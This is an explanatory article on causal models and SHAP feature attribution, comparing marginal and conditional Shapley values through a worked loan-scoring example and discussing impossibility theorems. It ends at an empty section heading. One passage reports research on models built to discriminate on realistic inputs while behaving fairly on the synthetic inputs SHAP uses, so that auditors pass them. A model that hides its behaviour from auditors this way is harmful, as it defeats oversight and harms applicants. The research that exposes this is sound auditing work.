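# Causal explanations in explainable AI: what causal models add to feature attribution

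## Background: attributions, causal models and a loan example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain the outputs of trained models. The model is usually a *prediction model*, a function trained on past cases that takes in a list of features (a person's income, savings and so on) and returns an output such as a credit score. Banks use such models to decide on loans and courts use them to decide on bail, and the people affected often want reasons. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from tables of data, cites an article of the EU's AI Act that gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever deploys a high-risk system.

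One common way to explain a prediction is *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. These scores look like statements about causes. A score of −12 for savings seems to mean that low savings reduced the result, and therefore that saving more would get the applicant the loan. Whether it would depends on facts about the world that the prediction model does not contain. A *causal model* is a way of writing those facts down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, treats attribution as the narrow problem of decomposing a single prediction into per-feature contributions. It lists confusing these contributions with causal effects among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

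### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the best-known attribution methods. Its core comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley developed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work when each partner's contribution depends on who else is already there. His method adds the partners one at a time, credits each with the amount they add to the proceeds, and averages these credits over all possible orders. SHAP treats the features as the partners and the prediction as the proceeds.

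The calculation needs a *value function*, v(S), which gives the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. With no features known, v(∅) is the model's average prediction. With all of them known, v(F) is the actual prediction. The *Shapley value* of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what feature i adds once the features in S are there. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

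Suppose a model predicts monthly rents from a flat's floor area and district, and its average prediction is 1,000. For one flat, the expected prediction is 1,400 if one knows only the area, 1,200 if one knows only the district, and 2,000 if one knows both. The two features can be added in either order. If area comes first, it adds 400 and the district then adds 600. If the district comes first, it adds 200 and area then adds 800. The contributions depend on the order because floor space is worth more in an expensive district. Shapley's method averages over both orders, so neither has to be chosen. The averages are 600 for area and 400 for the district, which add up to 1,000, the difference between the prediction for this flat and the average prediction.

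Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties. First, the scores and the average prediction sum to the actual prediction. Second, a feature that is absent from the input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall. The proof takes the value function as given, so it does not help anyone choose one. A choice is necessary because most models cannot run with a missing input. A lending formula needs a number for savings, for example, so computing the expected score "knowing only income" requires filling in savings somehow. The versions of SHAP differ in how they do this.

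### A loan application as a causal model

In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define causal inference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and they stress that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. A *structural causal model* is one way to state these assumptions. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable's value in terms of its causes.

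The standing example here comes from Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, who adapted it from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. It has three equations:

- savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit
- score = income + 5 × savings − 225,000, and the bank grants the loan if the score is above zero
- safety deposit box = yes if savings exceed 1,000,000, and no otherwise

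The equation for the score is the bank's prediction model, which uses only income and savings. The other two equations describe the bank's customers, whose savings are their initial deposit plus three tenths of their income, and who rent a box if they get rich. Income and the initial deposit have no equations because their causes lie outside the causal model.

The applicant who wants an explanation has an income of 75,000 and made an initial deposit of 2,500. Her savings are therefore 22,500 + 2,500 = 25,000. Her score is 75,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, so the bank turns her down.

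Causal modellers usually draw the equations as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the loan example, income and the deposit both point to savings, income and savings both point to the loan, and savings point to the box. The graph holds less information than the equations, since it shows that savings depend on income but not that the rate is 0.3. Each arrow stands for a direct cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If we add a variable for the monthly transfer into the savings account, income becomes an indirect cause of savings.

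Three positions in such a graph have names, and savings or income can illustrate all of them:

- A *mediator* lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Savings mediate between income and the loan: an extra 1,000 of income adds 1,000 to the score directly and another 1,500 by way of savings.
- A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Income raises savings and also raises the score by itself, so it confounds the relation between savings and the loan.
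- A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Savings are one, since income and the deposit both feed into them. Colliders cause trouble when people select on them. Income and deposit may have nothing to do with each other among customers at large, but among customers with savings of exactly 25,000 the higher earners must be those who started with less.

The equations are causal, and more than a summary of data, because they come with a rule for changing them. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. To work out the effect, we replace the equation for X with X = x, leave every other equation alone and solve again. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it. A randomised drug trial does this physically, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, in place of education,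 insurance and other usual influences. On the interventionist view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a suitably external causal process, whether or not it involves human action or intent, so a burglary that empties the account would qualify.

Beckers uses the safety deposit box to show why this matters for explanation. Everyone with a box has savings above 1,000,000, which put their score in the millions, so they all get a loan. A model trained on past decisions could well use the box to predict who gets a loan, and its predictions would be right. But if the refused applicant takes out a box in the hope of getting a loan, her intervention cuts the arrow from savings to the box. Her savings are still 25,000, and her score is still −25,000.

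Calculating probabilities requires a population as well as equations. The population used from here on is assumed for illustration and does not describe a real bank. Income is normally distributed with a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. The initial deposit is independent of income and also normally distributed, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 8,000. Mean savings are then 0.3 × 60,000 + 5,000 = 23,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the mean score is 60,000 + 115,000 − 225,000 = −50,000. About 22% of these people qualify for the loan. The normal distributions are convenient but have some odd results. About a quarter of deposits are negative, which can be read as an opening debt, and almost nobody in this population is rich enough for a box.

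Any SHAP explanation depends partly on the population, because SHAP compares a customer's score with the average. The applicant's score of −25,000 is 25,000 above the average of −50,000, so the attributions for her income and savings must sum to +25,000, even though the bank refused her because her score is below zero.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. His examples range from symptoms and aspirin to whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him. Here are the levels with questions about the loan, where Y is the bank's decision.

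| Level | Expression | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | P(Y given X = x) | Of the people who have savings of 35,000, how many get the loan? |
| Doing (intervention) | P(Y given do(X = x)) | If something set everyone's savings at 35,000, how many would get it? |
| Imagining otherwise (counterfactual) | P(Y under X = x, given that in fact X = x′ and Y = y′) | This applicant earned 75,000 and the bank refused her. Would she have got the loan on 90,000? |

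The first two rows sound alike but have different answers. With savings of 35,000, a person clears the threshold if their income is above 50,000. People who have saved that much tend to have good incomes. In this population, each 1,000 of savings above the mean goes with 1,200 of income above the mean, so their average income is 60,000 + 1.2 × 12,000 = 74,400, and 94% of them get the loan. If an intervention instead sets everyone's savings to 35,000, nobody's income changes, and savings no longer give any information about income. The average income stays at 60,000, and only 69% of people clear the threshold. The difference of 25 percentage points is due to the confounder.

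Observing a feature's value and setting it by intervention sometimes give the same probability of getting the loan. This is true of income, because nothing in the model causes it and so an intervention has no arrow to cut. Of the people with an income of 90,000, 73% get the loan, and 73% of everyone would get it if an intervention set all incomes to 90,000.

Sometimes the gap between observed and interventional probabilities is large enough to reverse the conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical drug that looks excellent because P(survival given drug) is 0.74 and P(survival given no drug) is 0.32. Under intervention, however, survival is 0.25 if everyone takes the drug and 0.40 if nobody does. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to the disease, the drug helps only them, and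 doctors prescribe it mainly on a symptom that only resistant people show. Treated patients therefore do well largely because they are resistant. A health official who took the difference between 0.74 and 0.32 as the drug's effect and gave it to everybody would cause deaths.

More data would not solve the official's problem. Pearl holds that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, however much data it yields. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this claim, showing that for almost all structural causal models, the data at one level do not determine the answers at higher levels. Suppose an analyst in the loan example has a complete table of incomes, savings and decisions but no record of initial deposits. She can compute the 94%, but to get the 69% she must also know that income produces savings. Her table would fit equally well if savings produced income,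 perhaps through interest. In that case, raising everyone's savings to 35,000 would raise incomes too, and 94% would get the loan. With normal distributions like these, the income and savings figures alone do not favour either direction. The analyst would have to learn the direction from an experiment or from knowledge of how people earn and save.

Bareinboim and colleagues and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) place supervised learning, the usual way to train a prediction model, on the level of seeing. A model trained this way can be very good at questions like the one whose answer was 94%, yet have no way to answer questions like the one whose answer was 69%.

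Counterfactual questions concern a single case that has already happened. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) gives the standard steps for answering them, which are abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background facts from what happened. The applicant's savings of 25,000 on an income of 75,000 imply an initial deposit of 2,500. Action replaces her income with 90,000. Prediction solves the equations again with the same deposit, which gives savings of 29,500 and a score of 90,000 + 147,500 − 225,000 = 12,500, so she would have got the loan.

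That is a stronger answer than the 73% from the level of doing. At an income of 90,000, the score is exactly five times the starting deposit, so people who started with a positive deposit get the loan and people who started in debt do not. An intervention on the whole population averages over both groups, while the counterfactual uses the fact that she started with a positive deposit. The counterfactual also needs more than a graph, because calculating it requires the coefficients 0.3 and 5.

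### What the person asking wants to know

An explanation of the refusal could serve three different needs, and much of the dispute over SHAP arises because people have different needs in mind.

An auditor checking the bank's formula or an engineer looking for a bug may want to know how the model works. The world outside the computer hardly matters to them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of the person from the corresponding number entered into the algorithm. The number causes the output, and one can intervene on it by typing a different one. If someone types 90,000 in the income field and leaves 25,000 in the savings field, the score is −10,000, which is still a refusal.

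Someone else may want to know how the world works, such as whether higher pay leads people to save or how a rise in the minimum wage would affect borrowing. *FADO* draws this contrast between a feature's usefulness for predicting an outcome and the effect of manipulating the feature in the process that generates the data. The safety deposit box is useful for predicting the outcome but has no effect on it. The initial deposit is in a way the reverse case. The bank's formula gives it no weight, but each extra 1,000 adds 5,000 to the score through its effect on savings.

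The applicant most likely wants to know what to do. Karimi and colleagues distinguish "why a prediction was output" from "how to act", and argue that the XAI literature had concentrated on the first question and assumed that answering it would also answer the second. The counterfactual calculation showed that it doesn't. If her income were actually 90,000, she would have 29,500 in savings and get the loan, but if only the income on the form were changed to 90,000, she would be refused. Both results are correct, so advice requires both the bank's formula and the equations for her finances, plus some idea of what she can change. The equations must also continue to hold, because Karimi and colleagues treat "what would have happened" and "what will happen" as one calculation on the condition that the laws of the system stay the same. This condition matters in practice because her savings would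 take time to grow after a pay rise, and the equations don't specify how long.

Beckers similarly distinguishes model explanations, for which he considers attributions appropriate, from *action-guiding explanations*, which remain true when someone acts on them. In the 2026 paper, Karimi goes further, arguing that every question in XAI is a causal question about some system. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the auditor's and the applicant's questions call for different causal models. The auditor's is the program itself, which she can run as often as she likes, while the applicant needs a model of people and their money, which she is not given.

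### Woodward's test for an explanation

Philosophers have not settled what counts as explaining an event such as the refusal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) lays out the main rival accounts. Mechanists want the parts and intermediate steps that connect an input to its outcome, so for them a trial showing that a drug works does not explain how it works. Michael Strevens starts from all the causal influences on an event and removes those that were not needed for it to happen. Interventionists, led by James Woodward, ask what would happen if things were changed, and Beckers sets out to make their account precise. It is also the natural account for someone explaining a loan decision, since the listener often asks next how to change the result.

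Woodward (2003) holds that an explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". Manipulating the factors it names must be a way to change the outcome, and its user must be able to work out what difference various changes would have made.

A useful explanation would tell the refused applicant how changes in her circumstances would affect the decision. "Successful applicants have a safety deposit box and you have none" fails this test, because getting one would not change the decision. "Your savings were too low" names a factor that would change it, but does not tell her how much more she needed or whether a higher salary would have been enough instead. With the lending formula and the savings equation, she can work out the decision for any income and any deposit.

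It is harder to judge whether a pair of attributions that sums to 25,000 meets Woodward's demand, because the pair doesn't explicitly address a what-if question. To find one, we have to specify what happens to the applicant's savings when her income goes from unknown to known, which is what a value function does. Beckers thinks that even Woodward's demand leaves something out. An applicant who hears that her income is high enough may spend her savings, so he thinks an explanation must also name the variables that people must not change if it is to stay true.

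## Computing SHAP: which causal question each version answers

SHAP has two common ways to fill in the refused applicant's savings when it treats only her income of 75,000 as known. One is to try the savings of all the bank's customers in turn and average the scores. The other is to try only the savings of customers who also earn 75,000. Those customers have saved more than most, so the second average is higher and income gets more of the credit.

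In symbols, let f be the prediction model, x_S the applicant's values for the known features S, and X_R the remaining features, which vary from customer to customer. The two value functions are

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S ]

*Marginal Shapley values* use the first and *conditional Shapley values* use the second. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small table. The marginal version keeps every row and overwrites the known columns with the applicant's values. The conditional version keeps only the rows that already contain those values. If the features are independent, the two versions agree, because the rows with an income of 75,000 then have the same spread of savings as the other rows. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

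### The loan score computed both ways

The score is a weighted sum, so its expected value comes from putting in the expected value of whatever is missing.

The marginal version replaces an unknown feature with its population mean, which is 60,000 for income and 23,000 for savings. Given only the applicant's income, the expected score is 75,000 + 5 × 23,000 − 225,000 = −35,000. Given only her savings, it is 60,000 + 5 × 25,000 − 225,000 = −40,000.

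The conditional version uses each feature to predict the other. People who earn 75,000 have average savings of 0.3 × 75,000 + 5,000 = 27,500, so their expected score is 75,000 + 137,500 − 225,000 = −12,500. To predict income from savings, each 1,000 of savings above the mean goes with an average of 1,200 of income above the mean. The applicant's savings are 2,000 above the mean, and people with the same savings earn 60,000 + 1.2 × 2,000 = 62,400 on average. Their expected score is 62,400 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −37,600.

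| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Income | −35,000 | −12,500 |
| Savings | −40,000 | −37,600 |
| Both | −25,000 | −25,000 |

The Shapley values follow from the differences between rows. In the marginal column, income adds 15,000 whether it comes first (from −50,000 to −35,000) or second (from −40,000 to −25,000), and savings add 10,000 either way. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 15,000 for income and 10,000 for savings.

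In the conditional column, the order matters. Income adds 37,500 if it comes first and 12,600 if it comes second, which averages to 25,050. Savings add 12,400 if they come first and −12,500 if they come second, which averages to −50. Both pairs of values sum to 25,000, as they must.

The applicant's above-average savings get a slightly negative score, even though the formula rewards saving, because two opposing effects nearly cancel. Savings of 25,000 raise the formula's expected output when nothing else is known about her, but lower it when her income is known, since people on her income have 27,500 on average.

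For a linear model with two features, Rozenfeld gives a formula for how much credit shifts between marginal and conditional SHAP. Let x₁ and x₂ be the features' values, measured in standard deviations from their means, ρ their correlation, and β₁ and β₂ their weights. Switching from marginal to conditional adds (ρ/2) × (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂) to feature 1's credit and subtracts the same amount from feature 2's. In the loan example, the correlation is 0.6, one standard deviation of income adds 20,000 points and one of savings adds 50,000, and the applicant is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in income and 0.2 above it in savings. Income's credit therefore rises by 0.3 × (37,500 − 4,000) = 10,050, from 15,000 to 25,050.

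Marginal SHAP measures how much the score changes at each step when someone takes another customer's form and replaces its figures with the applicant's, one at a time in a random order. Conditional SHAP measures how much someone's guess of the applicant's score changes as they learn her figures one at a time. On Pearl's levels, marginal SHAP is an intervention, although only on a form, and conditional SHAP is seeing.

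### What SHAP software computes

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then simplified the computation by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the conditional expectation equal to the marginal one. Their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, picks a set of features to treat as known, writes the applicant's values for those features into a sample of rows from the data, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. It repeats this for many sets and recovers all the Shapley values at once from a weighted linear regression. It has to sample the sets because 30 features have more than a billion possible sets.

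For linear models, they gave a shortcut that multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its mean. For the applicant, this gives 1 × (75,000 − 60,000) = 15,000 and 5 × (25,000 − 23,000) = 10,000, whereas the definition of SHAP gives 25,050 and −50.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) tabulates what each method defines and what its algorithm approximates. Kernel SHAP's definition uses the conditional version, but its algorithm approximates the marginal one. TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision-tree models, originally estimated the conditional version from the share of training cases that end up in each branch. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP package had since changed its tree explainer, in line with their argument for the marginal version.

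The package can still produce both versions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports both from the package's linear explainer for four prediction tasks on US census data. It classifies two well-known conditional methods as "interventional" and a well-known marginal one as "observational", the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' classification. So the label doesn't reliably show which version someone computed. Anyone who publishes SHAP values should state the explainer, setting and background data they used.

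### Setting an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues think the software was right and the definition wrong. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

Their argument builds on the distinction between a customer's actual income and the number in the income field. Typing 75,000 into the field cuts the arrow from the actual income to the field but leaves the other fields alone, so they still contain the values they would have had, in the usual combinations. The expected output is then

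E[ Y given do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument does not depend on whether income produces savings or the reverse, because neither has any effect on what happens inside the program once the fields are filled in.

They also give an example in which conditioning credits a feature that the model ignores. The model is f = x₁, and it does not use a second feature, x₂. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. For a person with both features equal to 1, the expected output is 1/2 before either is known. In the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises by 1/2, to 1. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ changes nothing. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. x₁ also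 gets 1/4, although it is the only feature the model uses. In the marginal version, setting x₂ does not change the expected output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 1/2.

Janzing and colleagues point out that this doesn't violate Shapley's condition that a partner who never adds anything receives nothing. The condition applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes with x₂ even though f doesn't.

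The same thing happens in the loan example if the bank adds a field for the initial deposit but doesn't use it in its formula. Any two of income, savings and deposit determine the third, so once two are known, adding the third doesn't change the expected score in the conditional version. Her deposit of 2,500 is below the average of 5,000, so knowing only the deposit gives an expected score of −62,500. Averaging over all six orders of the three fields gives conditional Shapley values of 20,850 for income, 8,300 for savings and −4,150 for the deposit. The marginal values are 15,000, 10,000 and 0.

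The value −4,150 does not correctly describe how the bank's formula treats the deposit. But it does not just reflect a chance correlation, because a small deposit does lower the applicant's score by lowering her savings. The conditional version would give the deposit the same credit even if the deposit and savings were correlated because savings affected the deposit, or because a common cause affected both.

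### The experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically. They used linear models because they thought the correct attribution was obvious there: the feature's weight times its distance from the mean.

In the first set of experiments, they simulated correlated, normally distributed features, using three features in one setting and ten in the other. They drew the weights at random but set one of the three and three of the ten to zero. In the second set, they used smartphone motion-sensor data with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three, and explained its prediction for one random row. They computed marginal values with the SHAP package and conditional values with the R package shapr. In both sets, the marginal values were much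 closer to the "true" attribution than the conditional values were. In the simulations, the marginal values were most precise for the features with zero weight, which makes sense because replacing the value of a feature that the model ignores adds no sampling noise.

However, this result does not support the marginal version over the conditional one. The benchmark is weight times distance from the mean, the same shortcut that Lundberg and Lee derived under independence, and for a linear model it exactly equals the marginal value. The marginal values could therefore differ from the benchmark only through sampling error, while the conditional values had to differ whenever the features were correlated. Against this benchmark, the conditional value of 25,050 for the applicant's income has an "error" of 10,050, but someone who wants to know what they can infer about her score from her income would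 not consider that an error. The experiments do show that the choice of version makes a visible difference on real data, but the case for the marginal version has to rest on the causal argument.

### Impossible inputs and credit for unused features

The main argument for conditioning is that the marginal version runs the model on inputs that could not occur. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal version, gives the example of a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence. Setting every age to 12 without changing the licence column produces many twelve-year-olds with licences. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If we hold the first two fixed and draw the third from the population, it will almost never equal their product.

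This would be harmless for the bank's formula, which applies the same weights to every input. But a neural network has learned nothing about twelve-year-olds with licences, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate. That output then goes into the average that explains a prediction about a real adult.

Testing a model on unrealistic inputs also lets its developer hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature when the input looks like a real person and behave differently on the unrealistic rows that Kernel SHAP produces. The resulting explanations look fair, so an auditor who relied on marginal values would pass a lender whose model discriminates when it scores real applicants.

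Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland therefore developed ways to estimate the conditional version. One method weights each row in the data by how close it is to the person's known values, so that the missing features come from similar people. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) presents two more methods, one that trains a model to fill in missing features realistically and one that learns the value function directly. The "data manifold" is the region of inputs that occur in practice, and the paper concludes that its experiments are compelling evidence against explanations that rely on inputs outside it.

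But conditioning has its own problems. With d features there are 2^d sets, and each needs its own conditional distribution, so explaining the model requires building a second, larger model of how the features relate. The results also depend on which features one lists. The applicant's savings have a conditional value of −50 if the deposit field is left out and 8,300 if it is included, although the bank's formula is the same. Kumar and colleagues apply this to discrimination, where a sensitive feature and a harmless one may always match. An audit that lists both will then give different numbers from an audit of the same model that lists only one. They call the choice between conditional and marginal values a "catch-22".

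Some users want features to get credit even when the model does not use them. In redlining, a lender refuses people from certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood stands in for race. A model that never sees race can still discriminate in this way. If race is among the listed features, the conditional version will usually give it a nonzero score, while the marginal version always gives it zero because the model does not use it. The nonzero score is a useful warning, but it shows only that race is informative about the prediction, not why.

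*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which SHAP's two inventors co-wrote, argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values, which it calls "true to the model," suit someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs. For someone studying relationships among the features and the outcome, conditional values are more suitable because they are "true to the data."

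Rozenfeld rejects this compromise. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the results from two orders. Taking income first gives 37,500 and −12,500, which would fit if income caused savings and causes were credited before their effects. Taking savings first gives 12,600 and 12,400, which would fit if savings caused income. Averaging the two results treats each feature as a cause of the other, but in a model without feedback, at most one of them can cause the other. He concludes that conditioning is unsound in principle, whereas impossible inputs are a practical problem that one can often reduce.

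His objection is convincing against anyone who reads conditional values as effects. It does not apply to someone who uses them to describe what the features reveal, because that person does not claim that any arrow exists. The practical problem is serious for flexible models, as the work on disguised discrimination shows. The marginal version is the better choice for a bank that wants to document its own formula, but an auditor who suspects a proxy has a reason to look at the conditional version as well.

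### Whether an attribution is causal

Beckers lists feature attribution among "purely associational measures" and cites Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as an example, but Janzing and colleagues call the marginal version of SHAP causal. These claims contradict each other if they are about the same thing.

Part of the conflict arises because each side has a different version of SHAP in mind. The paper that Beckers cites defines the conditional version, which "associational" describes well. The term does not fit Kernel SHAP, which experiments on the model by setting its inputs and running it on them.

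The rest depends on which system is meant. Janzing and colleagues explicitly mean the program, while Beckers considers actions in the world, where changing one feature can change another.

The intervention do(income = 75,000) gives a different average score on the forms than in the world. If someone types 75,000 into the income field of every form, the savings fields keep their average of 23,000 and the average score is −35,000. If everyone actually earned 75,000, their savings would average 27,500 and the average score would be −12,500. Setting savings to 25,000 gives an average score of −40,000 both on the forms and in the world, because savings do not affect income in this causal model. A third version of SHAP, *causal Shapley values*, uses the figures for the world.

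The two systems give the same averages whenever no input feature causes another, an assumption that Beckers calls *Independence*. Under this assumption, higher pay would leave people's savings unchanged, so changing the income on the form would have the same effect on the average score as changing people's actual income. Marginal Shapley values would then be causal in both senses. Beckers considers it obvious that the assumption rarely holds, and it fails in the loan example because income affects savings.

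So the marginal version is causal with respect to the program, but Beckers is right that this is not enough to guide action. Neither side claims that a marginal value of 15,000 shows what a rise in pay would do for the applicant. They disagree mostly about the word "causal", but the wording matters because readers could take "interventional SHAP" to mean that it predicts the effects of interventions in people's lives.

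### Predicting the response to a changed input

Even if marginal values are causal with respect to the program, they don't by themselves show how the program responds when someone changes an input. For the bank's formula, we can work this out if we also know how far the input is from its mean. The applicant's savings are 2,000 above the mean and get an attribution of 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by 2,000 gives 5, the weight on savings. A customer with savings of 21,000 gets −10,000 for them, yet more savings would raise this customer's score at the same rate as the applicant's. The sign shows whether the savings are above or below average, not which way to change them to raise the score.

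Outside linear models, even knowing a feature's mean may not help a person tell which way to change it. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has the maximum output, 2, so any change in x would lower it. Her Shapley value is also 2. She sees that her x is above average and has a positive Shapley value, and wrongly concludes that a higher x would be better. Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same here because there is only one feature.

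Multiplying features causes a related problem. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, and a person's values are 1 and 100. The expected output is 0 until both features are known, so whichever feature is revealed last gets credit for the whole output of 100. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature gets 50. Yet raising the first feature by 1 would add 100 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add 1.

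One partial remedy, which Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly proposed, is to compare the person with a deliberately chosen reference group instead of the whole population. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a successful customer who has an income of 80,000, savings of 40,000 and therefore a score of 55,000. The applicant's score is 80,000 lower, and the marginal values divide this into −5,000 for income and −75,000 for savings. These values are more informative about the refusal than two positive numbers. With a linear formula, the savings value also correctly predicts that entering savings of 40,000 on her form would raise her score by 75,000. Kumar and colleagues object that this does not hold for models in general, because the Shapley value averages several differences, and the effect of changing one input alone is only one of them.

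*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) generalizes such examples to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is *linear*, in the sense used here, if each feature in a model that sums separate functions of single features gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a line from a baseline input to the actual one. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold.

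They assume first that the feature can vary in a neighbourhood around the person's value and that some of the background data lie outside this neighbourhood. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

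Suppose a user looks at the attributions and guesses whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. Take the user's success rate on the rising model where the guess is least accurate, and the success rate on the falling model where it is least accurate. By the theorem, these two rates cannot sum to more than 1. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and someone who always answers "rising" gets 1 + 0 = 1. So in the worst case, using the attributions is no better than guessing without them. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as "rising" and "flat".

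The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the person but have the same attribution. For example, suppose a network scores people on savings alone, and half of the other customers have savings of 10,000 and half have 40,000. The applicant has 25,000 and a score of 10, and the average score of the others is 0, so completeness fixes her attribution at 10. In one network, the score is −20 at 10,000, rises through 10 at 25,000 and reaches 20 at 40,000. In another, it is 20 at 10,000, falls through 10 at 25,000 and reaches −20 at 40,000. The attribution is 10 in both, but extra savings would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second. The attribution depends on scores far from the applicant, and one can always change a flexible model's scores there to produce any attribution.

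This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, did better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on the image datasets.

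One of their two tests was harder on SHAP than it needed to be. It treated a high attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, whether the person's value was above or below average. This rule would fail on the bank's own formula, as the customer with savings of 21,000 shows. It may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline at each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below, than with a baseline at the mean. The rule comes from published applications, though, so it is a fair test of how people use the scores. The other test used only the size of the attribution to judge whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all, and SHAP did badly on that too. The theorem covers any rule, including one that takes the averages into account.

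Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria could be relaxed. The study treated criteria with values near zero as having no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem shows that this inference requires further assumptions about the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggested. In its account, their theorem assumes complex functions, while its own impossibility result needs only very simple functions and a single group of correlated features. It also criticises them for offering no clear way forward, and proposes attributions to groups of features, for which it proves a positive result. That result supports a different kind of attribution and does not refute the theorem about single-feature scores.

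The criticism is a little harsh, because Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it to find out. They calculate how many runs it takes to test whether a feature matters within a given range. If L is the steepest slope the model can have, δ the width of the range and ε the smallest change that counts, n random runs detect a real influence with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and never produce a false positive. With a slope of at most 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five runs give a probability of at least 92% for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

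The bank needs to run its formula only once to find out whether it would accept the applicant with savings of 31,000. It can enter that figure and leave her income at 75,000. The score is 75,000 + 155,000 − 225,000 = 5,000, which is enough for the loan.

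## Reading an attribution as an effect in the world

Entering a different savings figure on the form shows what would happen if the applicant's savings actually changed, but this doesn't work for income, because a higher income would raise her savings too. Anyone using an attribution to predict the effect of a real change therefore needs to know which features affect other features.

### Conditions for a causal reading

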